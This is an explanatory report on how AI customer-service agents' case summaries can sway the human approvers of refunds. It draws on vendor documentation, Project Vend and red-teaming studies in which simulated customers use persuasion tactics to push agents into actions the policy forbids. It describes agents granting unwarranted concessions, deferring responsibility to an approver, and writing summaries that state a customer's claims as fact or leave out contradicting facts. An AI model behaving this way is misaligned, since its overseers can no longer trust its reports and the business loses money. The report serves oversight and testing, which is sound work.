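# How AI agents' case summaries affect human approval of refunds and other customer concessions

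## What an approver sees when an AI agent asks to grant a concession

Some companies let AI agents handle customer disputes. These agents are language models that chat with the customer, look up the order and can take actions such as issuing a refund. Because those actions cost money, a company can require the agent to get permission from a person, the approver, before granting a concession above a set limit. A concession is anything of value that the company gives a customer beyond the ordinary sale, such as a refund, a credit, a discount or a waived fee.

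The approver usually took no part in the conversation with the customer. They often read only the case summary, which is the agent's written account of the dispute, and the agent's recommended decision, with or without reasons. A customer who persuades the agent may therefore persuade the approver as well.

No public experiment appears to have measured how often this happens. The closest evidence comes from related settings, where people approve the actions of other kinds of AI agents, read AI summaries of product reviews, take advice from AI systems, or judge a dispute after hearing only one side. Sources on the approval step itself include product documentation and the record of a small shop that the AI developer Anthropic ran in its own office.

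### One request, from the first message to the payment

In an invented case, a customer bought a coffee machine for $240, and it arrived 41 days ago. The shop accepts returns for 30 days, and a 12-month warranty covers repair. Any concession above $50 needs a person's approval.

The customer opens a chat with the shop's AI agent and asks for a refund because the machine has leaked since the first week. In message 17 of 23, the customer says the machine worked every morning until last Tuesday. The customer sends no photo, but mentions that their mother is ill and that they might post a public review. The shop has already given this customer two refunds in the past six months.

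At the start, only the customer knows when the leak began. By message 17, the customer has given the agent two conflicting versions. The agent can also consult the system records, which are the order, delivery, payment and refund data that the company holds independently of what the customer says. These records show the delivery date and the two earlier refunds, but not when the leak began. The agent could still ask for a photo.

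The agent decides to recommend a full refund. Since $240 is above the limit, the company's software holds the payment and sends a request to the approver. The agent writes the case summary, which might read: "Customer's coffee machine has leaked since the first week. Customer is upset, has an ill mother and may post a public review. Recommend full refund of $240."

Everything in that summary has some basis in the chat, but an approver who reads nothing else does not learn about message 17, the delivery date, the closed return window, the missing photo or the earlier refunds. They can check the chat and the order if the screen links to them and there is time. Otherwise they decide from the summary's three sentences. If they approve, the customer gets $240 and the case closes. The approver never finds out whether the decision was right unless somebody audits it later.

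The facts support a warranty repair. Returns closed 11 days ago, and the case for a refund depends on the customer's statement that the machine leaked from the first week. The customer later contradicted this in message 17, saying the leak started weeks after delivery. If the first statement had been true, an employee might fairly have made an exception, since the fault would have appeared while returns were still open.

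The agent could have summarised the same chat differently, starting with the delivery date and the warranty and mentioning the mother last. Framing means presenting the same facts in different words or a different order so that they suggest different decisions. The recommended decision may also affect the approver through anchoring, in which a figure or verdict seen first pulls later judgements towards it. An approver who starts from "full refund of $240" may find it harder to think of a repair.

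### What approval and handover screens show today

Stripe, a payments company, offers an approval step for refunds requested by AI agents. Software connects to a company's Stripe account with an API key, a credential that works much like a password, and the company can tag a key as belonging to an AI agent. According to Stripe's *Set up two-party approvals*, when the agent tries to create a refund, Stripe returns an error, holds the refund and files an approval request. A designated reviewer opens the request on the web or in a phone app, reviews its details and chooses Approve or Deny. Stripe releases the refund automatically if the reviewer approves it and changes nothing if the reviewer denies it. An unanswered request expires after 14 days.

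By default, this rule applies to every refund an agent requests. An administrator can narrow it to refunds above a certain amount, which would give the coffee machine shop its $50 limit, or to cases where too many requests arrive within a set time. A single well-argued request would not trigger the second condition.

The agent can attach a reason to the request. Stripe's sample reason, "Customer support request for Jenny Rosen", identifies the customer but doesn't explain why she should get a refund. An administrator can write instructions asking for a proper justification, but Stripe's instructions never mention the customer's conversation, so the reviewer would learn about it only from the agent. According to Stripe's *API keys*, the rules are meant to guard against agent mistakes, unexpected behaviour and hallucinations (confident output with no basis in fact). Persuasion by a customer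 is a different problem, because an agent can accurately report what a customer told it and still request an unjustified concession.

Zendesk, which makes customer service software, leaves more room for text. Its documentation gives refunds above a certain threshold as an example of when to seek approval, and a team lead as a possible approver. (An "agent" in this documentation is normally a human support worker.) The requester writes a subject line and a description, and Zendesk tells them to include any details the approver needs to decide. The description is limited to 500 characters, or about a paragraph, in one copy of Zendesk's instructions and to 2,500 in another.

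According to Zendesk's *Approval Requests*, a reference for programmers, each request also includes the number of its support ticket. An approver with access to that ticket can read it. An approver who is a support worker can also ask questions by commenting on the request before approving or denying it. Zendesk added these comments after noticing that approvers were using separate channels, which may mean that the descriptions often left out information they wanted.

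Staff used to create Zendesk's approval requests by hand while working on tickets. Zendesk (2026) announced in April that automated workflows could send them too. The automation company Workato already has AI agents that file their own requests, and Workato's *Business approvals* states that the approver receives the information in the request. When an agent files the request, it decides what the approver reads, unless the company fixes the contents in advance.

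A handover is different from an approval, in that a human employee takes over the conversation and finishes the job. Concessions can travel this way as well. In Intercom's *AI-Human Collaboration in Support*, the reasons for its AI agent, Fin, to hand a customer over include policy exceptions that need a manager's approval and billing disputes above a threshold. Intercom advises companies to have Fin leave a note covering:

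- what the customer asked for;
- what Fin collected, including the results of system lookups;
- what Fin found when it checked those results or the customer's eligibility;
- why Fin stopped;
- what the employee should do next.

Intercom's sample note resembles the coffee machine case. A customer wants a $299 refund. The policy allows refunds within 30 days of the charge, the invoice is 34 days old, and the customer is on the Enterprise plan. Fin recommends reviewing the case with the account manager before declining. This note is far better than the three-sentence one about the coffee machine because it includes the fact that counts most against the refund, though its recommendation still leans towards the customer.

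Intercom also advises managers to teach the staff who receive these notes that they need not repeat a lookup Fin has already run, and that their job is not to "compete with or second-guess Fin". This is sensible on most tickets and saves time, but it is poor advice for an approver, because the purpose of the approval step is to have somebody second-guess the agent.

According to Intercom's *Escalate to a human*, when another program tells Fin to hand over a conversation, Fin by default summarises it and opens a new conversation for the employee, with the summary as an internal note. If a second AI agent is coordinating the work, it can add background text, which appears above the summary. Intercom's example is "Customer is requesting a refund and is frustrated." An employee reading from the top would learn that the customer is frustrated before seeing any facts about the order. The summaries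 appeal to busy teams because staff can read the note instead of scrolling through everything to find out what Fin has already covered, as they used to do, according to a post on Intercom's user forum, *Save time and avoid repetition with AI Summaries* (2025).

Other products put more of the conversation in front of the employee. With Ada's *Attach chat summaries to handoff transcripts*, the employee receives the transcript with a summary after the last message. Cisco's assistant summarizes the reason for contact, the reason for the transfer and the context of the conversation. In NICE's *Handle Approval Requests in Agent*, the approver sees the employee's whole conversation with the customer, with the message awaiting approval marked. NICE designed that screen for checking outgoing messages, but the same layout could be used for refunds.

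Documentation of this sort is good evidence of what a company can switch on and what vendors recommend, but no evidence of what approvers read before they press the button. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, reviewed a wider range of 63 public documents about AI agents, 46 of them research papers. They could clearly identify records of the agent's actions in 37 of the documents. Only 6 clearly showed where the checkpoints were, and only 4 clearly showed whether anyone independent checked the agent's work. They also warn that the system that acted may itself write the explanation used to justify the action, as happens when an agent writes its own case summary. Their sample favoured documents with a lot of technical detail, and they counted only what the documents disclose, so companies may well have checks that outsiders cannot see.

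### Why the overall approval rate is not enough

A request is warranted if the full facts and the company's policy support the concession, and unwarranted otherwise. Calling a request unwarranted does not imply fraud. The owner of the coffee machine may well have a broken machine and a good claim to a repair, but the request for $240 is still unwarranted.

Two figures describe how well the approver tells warranted requests from unwarranted ones. The warranted approval rate is the share of warranted requests that the approver accepts, and it should be high. The unwarranted approval rate is the same share for unwarranted requests, and it should be low. Neither figure is much use alone, since an approver who refuses everything has an unwarranted approval rate of zero but treats many customers badly.

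What companies have to hand is the overall approval rate. Stripe, for instance, logs every approval and denial, and anyone can divide one by the total. But the overall rate mixes the two figures together:

overall rate = (share of requests that are warranted × warranted approval rate) + (share that are unwarranted × unwarranted approval rate)

Suppose three approvers, Ana, Ben and Carla, each receive 100 requests, of which 80 are warranted and 20 are not.

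| Approver | Warranted requests accepted | Unwarranted requests accepted | Overall approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 80 of 80 (100%) | 0 of 20 (0%) | 80% |
| Ben | 64 of 80 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) | 80% |
| Carla | 60 of 80 (75%) | 20 of 20 (100%) | 80% |

Ana, Ben and Carla each approve four requests in five, so they look identical on a report of overall approval rates. Ana makes no mistakes. Ben approves requests at random, whatever their merits. Carla refuses 20 customers who had a good case and pays all 20 who did not.

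The overall approval rate can also fall while unwarranted concessions increase. For example, an approver might accept 95% of warranted requests and 40% of unwarranted ones. If 80 of every 100 requests are warranted, the approver accepts 84, of which 8 are unwarranted. If customers then get better at persuading the agent, and only 50 of every 100 requests are warranted, the approver accepts about 68, of which 20 are unwarranted. The approver looks stricter but is judging requests exactly as before.

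To calculate the two separate rates, somebody has to establish the facts of each request, or of a sample, without relying on the case summary. For the coffee machine, that means reading as far as message 17. Intercom recommends measuring handovers by how complete the notes are, how long staff take, how many cases staff resolve, how much effort customers report, and whether staff think Fin was right to hand the case over. None of these measures involves checking the facts independently, so a team could do well on all of them and still grant a refund to everyone who asks persuasively.

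### Project Vend

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) is the main public record of an AI agent asking a superior for leniency towards customers. Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, set up a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. A version of Claude, Anthropic's language model, ran the shop under the name Claudius. The customers were Anthropic employees, and some of them tried hard to outsmart Claudius.

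In the first phase, Claudius ran on Claude Sonnet 3.7 and had no manager. Anthropic found that employees talked it into numerous discount codes over Slack, and that many others then used those discounts to lower prices it had already quoted. Claudius also gave some items away, from a bag of chips to a tungsten cube. One employee asked why it offered a 25% staff discount when 99% of its customers were staff. Claudius praised the point and announced that it would end discount codes, but was offering them again within days. The shop lost money. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it far too willing to agree to requests.

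For the second phase, Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, an AI CEO named Seymour Cash. Cash set sales targets and told Claudius to get its approval for all financial decisions and to sell nothing at a margin below 50%. After Cash arrived, discounts fell by about 80% and giveaways halved. Cash refused more than a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently.

The CEO also approved about eight times as many requests as it refused, or roughly 89% overall. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic notes that both cost the shop all the revenue from a sale, whereas a discount may cost only part of it. An auditor who tracked only discounts would have judged the CEO a success. Anthropic thinks the shop may have started making money in spite of the CEO.

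It is also uncertain whether Cash caused the fall in discounts. In the same phase, Anthropic moved Claudius to newer models (Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5), showed it what it had paid for its stock, improved its instructions and made it follow set procedures before quoting a price. The employees had also begun to tire of pressing it for deals. Anthropic does not sort the requests into warranted and unwarranted ones, so the 89% approval rate could in principle reflect careful decisions on mostly reasonable requests, although the refunds and credits make that hard to believe.

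The main difference between Project Vend and an ordinary approval step is that the manager, Cash, was an AI built on the same underlying model as Claudius. Anthropic observed that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots. When an engineer proposed fixing a price in advance for a large order of onions, both agents were ready to go ahead, and another employee had to tell them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. A human approver would bring different knowledge and different weaknesses, so the eight-to-one ratio does not predict what people would do.

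One episode may carry over better. Claudius was in the middle of hiring a security guard at $10 an hour when a staff member objected that it had no authority to do so. Claudius backed off and replied that this "would need CEO approval anyway". An agent that can point to an approver has less reason to be strict itself, and if the approver trusts the agent's account, neither has checked the request. This is only one exchange, and Anthropic did not test whether having a manager made Claudius more lenient.

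Anthropic's report does not isolate the effect of how Claudius worded its requests. Cash may have approved the requests because of their wording, because the two agents ran on the same model, or because a model trained to be helpful tends to agree. To separate these explanations, a tester would need paired transcripts, two versions of the same customer conversation with identical facts, one worded plainly and the other persuasively. The tester would run both through the same agent and compare the resulting summaries, then the approver's decisions.

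## How a customer's persuasion gets into the agent's summary

A customer can influence the case summary in three ways. The customer may persuade the agent to argue for the concession. The agent may stay neutral but record the customer's claims as established facts. Or the agent may give each topic as much space as the customer did, so that whatever the customer repeated most fills most of the summary. One chat can produce all three, but they need different fixes, and an approver is more likely to notice some than others.

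In the coffee machine case, an agent that has taken the customer's side might write: "The customer has been very patient with a faulty machine. Returns closed 11 days ago, but an exception is clearly fair. Recommend full refund of $240." The approver can at least see that this is an argument and disagree with it.

An agent that restates claims as facts might write: "Machine has leaked since the first week, while returns were still open. Customer wants a refund. Warranty covers repair." Only the customer's word supports the first sentence, and the customer contradicted it in message 17. Yet the summary looks neutral and even mentions the repair. An approver who applies the policy sensibly to that first sentence could approve an unwarranted request.

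Now suppose the customer says in five messages that the machine has leaked since the first week, and only in message 17 that it worked until last Tuesday. An agent that emphasizes whatever the customer repeats most might write: "Customer reports a leak since the first week and has asked for a refund several times. Very distressed, mother is ill, considering a public review." Every statement is accurate, and the agent attributes the claim to the customer. But the agent has left out message 17 because it was one remark in a long chat, and the approver has no way of noticing the omission.

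Researchers have mostly studied whether customers can persuade agents. There is less evidence on agents restating customers' claims as facts, and hardly any on repetition. No agent in the experiments below wrote a case summary for an approver, so the rates indicate how easily customers influence agents, not how often summaries mislead.

### How often customers win agents over

*TACT-Bench* (Hashemi Rad, Wu and colleagues, 2026) simulated a shop's support chat. Six AI models acted as the support agent, each with a retail policy, a customer database and 33 tools for looking things up and taking action. Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, played the customer and tried to get something the policy explicitly forbade, such as a new gift card sent to an outside email address without the required approval. It could not see the policy, but it had a persona, a story and a list of tactics to work through whenever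 the agent resisted. The tactics included urgency, claiming authority, claiming that an earlier agent had already agreed or that the records were out of date, and threatening to go to a manager.

A comparison version used the same tasks and a simulated customer with the same goal and facts but no set tactics. In another version, the customer completed an unrelated, legitimate request before turning to the forbidden one. The table gives the share of conversations in which the agent failed.

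| Model | No set tactics | Story and tactics | Story and tactics after a legitimate request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 12% | 28% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 20% | 34% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 22% | 36% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 17% | 42% | 66% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 29% | 47% | 64% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 23% | 48% | 64% |

The story and tactics nearly doubled the average failure rate, from about 20% to 39%, although the customer's goal and the company's records stayed the same. An earlier legitimate request raised it to 56%. Sending two of the models the full policy again just before the forbidden request did not help; they failed in 51% of conversations, against 50% without the reminder. Two published defences, one that checks each action against the database and one that has a second model review it, each lowered the average only to about 30%.

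These figures overstate how often the customer got the forbidden item, because Hashemi Rad and colleagues also counted a failure when the agent resisted but then did not complete the legitimate alternative that the customer finally accepted. Few real customers are as persistent as the simulated one. The agents could also act on their own authority, and an agent that only makes recommendations might be stricter or more lenient. The only hint from Project Vend is Claudius's remark about needing CEO approval, which suggests more leniency.

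Zhang (2025), in *Language Model Agents Under Attack*, found lower rates in a much shorter test. Five models each answered 100 scripted messages from customers seeking benefits they were not entitled to, across ten kinds of customer service. The models had no tools, and the customers could not reply. Adjusted for the kind of service and the scorer, the customers' success rate ranged from 6.5% against Claude Opus 4.1 to 26.5% against DeepSeek v3.2. It varied even more by kind of service, from about 56% with airline support to 13% to 17% with a shopping hotline and 6% or less with a second-hand marketplace, so the airline figure is a poor estimate for a shop.

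Zhang's two scorers were AI models that were also among the five being tested. The scripts also relied mostly on technical tricks, such as giving the agent a new role or splitting a forbidden request into harmless-looking parts. A customer upset about a leaking coffee machine is unlikely to try either, so these rates are better evidence about deliberate abuse than about ordinary persuasion.

Knowing the rules can help a customer get an agent to break them. In an older experiment, reported in *Effective Red-Teaming of Policy-Adherent Agents*, Nakash, Kour and colleagues (2025) gave a simulated airline customer the company's policy, a plan for getting around it and advice on which true facts to keep quiet. This customer got a GPT-4o agent to take the forbidden action in 70% of attempts, compared with 50% for a customer who relied on emotional appeals and 42.5% for one who simply asked.

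The test covered only 20 airline tasks, and newer models have replaced GPT-4o, so the rates are out of date. The tactic still suits refund requests because shops usually publish their returns policies. A customer who has read a 30-day rule has a reason to say that the fault appeared in the first week.

### Pressure without new information

A customer trying to persuade an agent usually gives it information, true or false, and also applies pressure by insisting, complaining or telling the agent that its answer is wrong. In *Do Social Influence Pressures Move LLM Agents?*, Wang (2026) separated the two in a simulated audit.

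Wang had models play an auditor and estimate how much a manufacturer should set aside for unpaid bills, unsaleable stock or warranty claims. A partner in the audit firm, a colleague, a reviewer from another firm, or the client's chief financial officer (CFO) then told the model, without giving a reason, that its estimate was too high or too low. The study covered eight models in twelve configurations, with about 9,000 follow-up messages in all.

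The CFO asking for a lower estimate most resembles a customer asking for a refund, because both stand to gain. The GPT-6 models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never lowered an estimate at the CFO's request. Claude Haiku 5.5 did so in about a third of trials, and Qwen3.8, a smaller open model, in about a quarter. Every configuration changed at least some estimates when a partner disagreed, though the partner, like the CFO, gave no reason.

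Information had a much larger effect on most of the models. In half the initial assessments, the client's management backed its explanation with a signed agreement, a schedule of later events and an approval memo. These documents came from the same side as the CFO, which had an interest in the outcome. With them, eleven of the twelve configurations moved significantly towards management's figure, ten of them by 20% to 70% of the gap between that figure and the audit team's.

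A customer who persuades one of the stronger current models is therefore more likely to do it with a plausible detail or document than by simply insisting, so it matters whether the agent can check the detail. But Wang tested a single push with no argument, while the simulated customers in *TACT-Bench* argued, adapted and persisted. An auditor is also expected to be sceptical of the client, whereas a company normally tells its support agent to help the customer.

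Approvers can influence the agent too. An approver might write back to the agent that $240 looks too high and receive a lower recommendation with new reasons. Wang warns that this can look like two independent judgements when the agent has only deferred to the approver.

### Claims restated as facts

An agent that cannot check a claim may accept it. Balakavi (2026), in *Persuaded, Not Informed*, tested this on 100 sales-call transcripts from a public benchmark. Models had to judge whether each deal was sound, including whether the order fitted the buyer's budget and the company could install it in time. In 31 of the calls, the sales representative gave an assurance that the price list or installation policy contradicted. In one example, the representative said the order fitted the budget and would take a day to install, but it was $1,400 over budget and needed three days.

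Seven models from four companies, including recent ones such as Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, accepted the false assurances in 87% to 97% of those 31 cases when reading only the transcripts. A sales representative wants a deal to go through much as a customer wants a refund, so the result suggests that an agent writing a summary from the chat alone could also accept a customer's false claims.

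The test does not prove that the assurances caused the mistakes. The models had no price list, and might have missed the same problems even if the representative had given none. Only three of the unsound deals involved no assurance, too few for a comparison. The test also involved no refunds, and its author works at a company, AmpUp.

When Balakavi gave the price list and policy to GPT-4o-mini, an older and cheaper model, it found more of the real faults but also objected to many sound deals, and its share of fully correct answers fell from 41% to 18%. The share rose to 85% when the model only extracted quantities and dates and ordinary code did the comparison. Stronger models gained less from the code. Claude Sonnet 5 scored 76% doing the comparison itself and 80% with code.

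In the coffee machine case, code can check that 41 days is more than 30 no matter how moving the customer's message is, but it cannot determine when the leak began.

Agents are more careful when a record openly contradicts the user. In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave agents requests such as deleting a folder that the user called empty, although its record showed one item inside. Twenty-seven earlier agents that reliably did the job when the claim was true still went ahead in 28% of runs when it was false. They went ahead in 67% when the user made no claim, so the claim seems to have prompted them to check. The newest Claude and GPT models never acted on the false claim.

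The newest models did much worse when the search tool hid the problem. In one task, two customers with the same name had flight bookings, but the tool returned only one booking and gave no sign of the other. The models acted on that booking in at least 93% of runs. A company can therefore undo much of an agent's caution by giving it incomplete search results.

Zhao and colleagues used short, plain requests without persuasion, and the contradictions in their cases were in the records. In the coffee machine case, the contradiction is in the chat, and the agent has to connect two of the 23 messages to find it.

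Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) examined the reasons that models wrote down, which makes their study, *Loyal Agents*, more relevant to case summaries. They added manipulative material, such as fabricated endorsements and false urgency, to the information for financial, shopping and similar decisions. Claude Opus 4.8 made the correct choice 87.9% of the time and GPT-5.5 84.1%. They also scored how well the legitimate evidence supported each stated reason. Claude Opus 4.8 averaged 85.8% and GPT-5.5 87.4%. Some of the errors may have been unrelated to the manipulation.

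When Huang and colleagues prompted the two models to reason about loyalty to the person they were acting for, the scores for the models' stated reasons rose to 92.7% and 90.4%, but their choices became very slightly worse. Similarly, a company that instructs its agent to rely on proper evidence may get summaries that look better supported without getting better recommendations.

### Repetition and forceful language

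No public experiment appears to have tested whether an AI summary becomes more favourable when the same facts are written more persuasively. Summaries can change the tone of their source, however. *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content* (2025) reports such changes in roughly 15% of cases for most of the older models it covers and 34.5% for one.

One small piece of evidence suggests that sending more messages doesn't always help the customer. When Hashemi Rad and colleagues spread the same facts and request over more, shorter messages, that change alone did not raise Mistral-Large-3's failure rate. But they measured the agent's actions rather than its account of the chat, and the customer divided up the request rather than repeating it. A company would have to test on its own agent whether repetition makes a summary leave out facts like the one in message 17.

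### Testing an agent with paired transcripts

With paired transcripts, a company can see how much the wording alone changes what its agent writes. The test takes five steps.

1. For each dispute, write a fact sheet that lists what the system records show, what the customer claims, where the customer contradicts themselves and which outcome the policy supports. Include both warranted and unwarranted requests.
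2. Write both transcripts from the sheet. The persuasive customer may plead, flatter, repeat things, describe the harm vividly or press for a quick answer, but may not add a claim or a document.
3. Ask a colleague who has not seen the fact sheet to list the facts in each transcript, and correct any mismatch.
4. Run the agent on each transcript in a separate session, with the same model version, instructions, records and approval limit.
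5. Have somebody compare the two summaries without knowing which transcript produced which.

The second step is the easiest to get wrong. The mother's illness and the possible review must appear in both versions of the coffee machine chat, because the customer said them. The plain version mentions each once, while the persuasive version can dwell on them. Message 17 must also be in both. If only the persuasive customer says that a repair shop found a factory fault, the test no longer isolates persuasion, because an agent should respond to new evidence.

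The person comparing the summaries records four things. For the coffee machine, a bad result might look like this:

| What to compare | Plain version | Persuasive version |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended decision | Warranty repair | Refund |
| Amount | $0 | $240 |
| Customer's claims stated as fact | None | Leak began in the first week |
| Facts dropped | None | Message 17, delivery date, missing photo, earlier refunds |

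In a written transcript, the agent's replies can stay the same in both versions. This allows a clean comparison of the summaries, but it cannot show a customer's persistence gradually swaying the agent. To test that, a company can have a simulated customer talk to the live agent, as in *TACT-Bench*. The two conversations will then diverge, and their facts may no longer match exactly, so it makes sense to run both kinds of test.

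### Working out whether the wording made a difference

Suppose a company writes 40 pairs and counts how often its agent recommends a refund:

| | Plain version: refund | Plain version: no refund |
|---|---|---|
| **Persuasive version: refund** | 14 | 12 |
| **Persuasive version: no refund** | 2 | 12 |

The agent recommended a refund for 26 of the 40 persuasive transcripts (65%) and 16 of the 40 plain ones (40%). To check whether chance could explain the gap, the company can use the exact McNemar test, which is designed for paired yes-or-no results. The test uses only the 14 of 40 pairs in which the two versions got different recommendations. If the wording made no difference, the refund recommendation in each of those pairs would be equally likely to be for the persuasive version or the plain one.

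Fourteen coin tosses can come out in 2¹⁴, or 16,384, equally likely ways. There is 1 way to get no heads, 14 ways to get one and 91 ways to get two, which makes 106 ways to get two or fewer. Doubling this to include equally lopsided results in the other direction gives

p = 2 × 106 / 16,384 ≈ 0.013

If the wording had no effect, a split at least as uneven as 12 to 2 would occur about 1.3% of the time, so the company has good reason to think persuasion is changing its agent's recommendations. The size of the effect is much less certain. The gap in this sample is 25 percentage points, with an approximate 95% confidence interval of 8 to 42. A smaller test could easily have missed the effect, since a split of 6 to 1 among 20 pairs gives a p-value of 0.125.

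### What to do with a failed test

In each of the 14 changed pairs, the agent gave different answers to the same facts, and the fact sheet shows which answer was right. Perhaps nine of the 12 refunds that only the persuasive customer received were unwarranted. The other three were warranted, so the plain-spoken customers should have received refunds too. Telling the agent to be stricter might prevent some of the unwarranted refunds, but it would not help those three plain-spoken customers.

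The fact sheets are also needed for the 26 pairs that did not change, because an agent that recommends a refund to everyone would show no difference between the two versions and still be useless to the approver.

The other comparisons help show where the problem is. If the summary is accurate in both versions but the recommendation changes, the customer has probably persuaded the agent, and the company can move simple eligibility checks into code. If the summary presents the customer's claims as facts, the company can require the agent to give the source of each statement. If the summary leaves out facts, the company can make the agent fill in fixed fields for the delivery date, earlier refunds and contradictions. It could also have a separate model write the summary. Whatever the company changes, it should repeat the test with new disputes, because a fix may work only on the 40 it was designed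 around.

A single run of the test is not enough, because the same model can give different answers to the same input. Balakavi ran two models twice at or near their most repeatable setting, and their accuracy shifted by 6 to 9 percentage points. When Wang repeated part of the audit experiment, Opus and Sonnet gave much the same results, but the share of trials in which Haiku changed its estimate rose by 8 percentage points.

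In a borderline dispute, the agent might recommend a refund half the time, whatever the wording. If the company runs the persuasive and plain versions once each, the two recommendations will then differ half the time by chance. The McNemar test allows for this across the whole set of disputes, but one changed pair can't show whether persuasion decided that case. If the company runs each version five times and gets five refunds from the persuasive version and one from the plain version, the case is much clearer. The company should still count this as one dispute, because treating five runs of 40 pairs as 200 separate pairs would make the result look more certain than it is.

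Repeated runs also reveal failures that a determined customer could exploit by starting a new chat. In the experiment by Nakash and colleagues, the customer with a plan succeeded in 70% of single attempts, but the chance of at least one success in three attempts was about 84%. If each chat were independent, an agent that recommends an unwarranted refund in one run out of five would have about a 49% chance of doing so at least once in three chats. Tests with human approvers are needed to find out whether they would then pay the refund.

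## How the wording of a summary moves the decision

An agent's summary can state every fact correctly and still influence the approver through its wording. "The customer just missed the return window" and "the customer is asking 11 days after returns closed" describe the same delay, but the first makes a refund sound like a small kindness. Psychologists have measured framing effects like this for more than 40 years. None of the experiments below asked approvers to decide on refunds, so the results are only a rough guide to what a company would see.

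### Experiments on framing

*The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) reports the best-known experiment, in which people chose between two programmes against a disease expected to kill 600. One programme would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. About three-quarters chose the certain option.

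A second group chose between the same two programmes, described in terms of deaths. 400 people would die under the first. The second carried a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Fewer than a quarter of this group chose the certain option, although its outcome was the same as before.

Later studies found smaller effects. *The Influence of Framing on Risky Decisions* (Kühberger, 1998) combined 136 papers and found an average effect of about 0.3 standard deviations, with large differences between types of experiment. *Investigating Variation in Replicability* (Klein et al., 2014) repeated the disease problem with 36 groups of participants and found an effect of about 0.6 standard deviations, roughly half the original size. If half of approvers would accept a borderline request in one wording, an effect of 0.3 standard deviations would mean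 that roughly 62% accept it in the other.

Rating minced beef from its label is closer to an approver's task than choosing between a certainty and a gamble, which approvers rarely do. Levin and Gaeth (1988), in *How Consumers are Affected by the Framing of Attribute Information*, found that people rated beef more favourably when the label said "75% lean" than when it said "25% fat". The difference shrank once people had tasted the meat. Levin and Gaeth's explanation is that people average the label with whatever else they know, so tasting the beef reduces the label's weight.

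An approver who reads only the case summary relies on its description of the case. Looking at the evidence directly, such as a photo of the leak or the delivery record, may make the summary's wording less influential.

### Sympathetic detail about one person

The customer with the coffee machine mentions an ill mother, and an agent could put that detail in the first line of the summary or the last. The closest research is on charitable giving. In *Sympathy and Callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2007) found that people gave about twice as much after reading about one hungry girl as after reading statistics about hunger among millions.

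That result has held up less well than the framing effect. *The Identifiable Victim Effect* (Lee and Feeley, 2016) combined 41 studies and found an average correlation of only 0.05, or about 0.1 standard deviations. *Revisiting and Rethinking the Identifiable Victim Effect* (Maier, Wong and Feldman, 2023) repeated parts of the 2007 work with about 1,000 people and found no effect, though its participants made hypothetical donations and the original ones gave real money. The paper also found signs that journals had favoured positive results, so even the 0.05 average may be too high.

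These experiments compare one person with a crowd, but an approver always considers one customer. None of them tested whether mentioning the mother makes the same refund more likely, which is what a company needs to know. The better argument for keeping her out of the first line is that her illness has no bearing on whether the shop owes a refund or a repair. If a company makes exceptions for hardship, her illness is relevant, and the summary should treat it like any other relevant fact.

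### The UC San Diego experiment

Researchers at the University of California San Diego tested whether a change of tone in an AI summary affects what people decide. According to UC San Diego's *How Much Does Chatbot Bias Influence Users?*, 70 people read either original reviews of products such as headsets, headlamps and radios or AI summaries of those reviews, then said whether they would buy. Live Science's *Reading AI summaries makes people more likely to buy something* reports that they said they would buy in 83.7% of cases after reading the summaries and in 52.3% after reading the reviews.

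UC San Diego says customers were 32% more likely to buy after reading a summary, but the gap is about 31 percentage points, which makes them 60% more likely. The research paper, *Quantifying Cognitive Bias Induction in LLM-Generated Content*, reports a much smaller effect on price, with people willing to pay only 4.5% more for the same product.

The researchers deliberately picked summaries in which the model had turned a neutral or negative review into a positive one, so the 31-point gap is not the average effect of reading an AI summary. They also compared those summaries with the original reviews rather than with accurate summaries, so some of the gap may come from reading a shorter text.

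The choices were hypothetical and the stakes were low. An approver spends the company's money, has a policy to apply and may have seen hundreds of similar requests, all of which could weaken the effect. But an approver who starts out sceptical may still be swayed. In *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2025), people exposed to politically slanted models made decisions that matched the slant, even when the slant went against their own party.

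### How often AI summaries change the tone

An earlier version of the San Diego paper shows how rare the selected summaries were. In *How Much Content Do LLMs Generate That Induces Cognitive Bias in Users?*, Alessa, Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues (2025) had four models summarise 1,000 Amazon reviews of electronics and 1,000 news interviews. GPT-4o-mini labelled each original and each summary as positive, neutral or negative. The summary's label differed from the original's in 21.86% of cases. The four models were GPT-3.5 Turbo, two Llama models and Phi-3-mini, which are all now old.

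For the Amazon reviews, the changes were as follows, as a share of all summaries:

| Change from review to summary | GPT-3.5 Turbo and the Llama models | Phi-3-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Positive to neutral | 6.2–7.4% | 21.2% |
| Negative to neutral | 2.8–3.9% | 6.9% |
| Neutral to positive | 1.8–2.6% | 1.6% |
| Negative to positive | 1.4–2.1% | 2.2% |
| Neutral to negative | 0.5–0.6% | 0.8% |
| Positive to negative | 0.2–0.7% | 1.8% |

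The most common change was from positive to neutral, which would tend to discourage buyers. Only about 4% of summaries changed from neutral or negative to positive, which is the change the buying experiment tested. If each of those raised purchases by 31 percentage points and the rest had no effect, purchases would rise by an average of just over one percentage point.

For an approver, though, a low average can hide a higher rate in the cases where errors do harm. Complete reversals were about 2% of all summaries, but if only a fifth of the reviews were negative, they would be 10% of the summaries of negative reviews. Similarly, a misleading tone could be rare across all refund requests but common among unwarranted ones, especially if customers can cause it by writing persuasively.

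The measure is crude because GPT-4o-mini had to give each review a single label, even if the review mixed praise and complaints. Alessa and colleagues checked the model by having it guess the star ratings of 500 reviews, and it put 92% in the right category. Some of the apparent changes of tone are therefore probably labelling errors.

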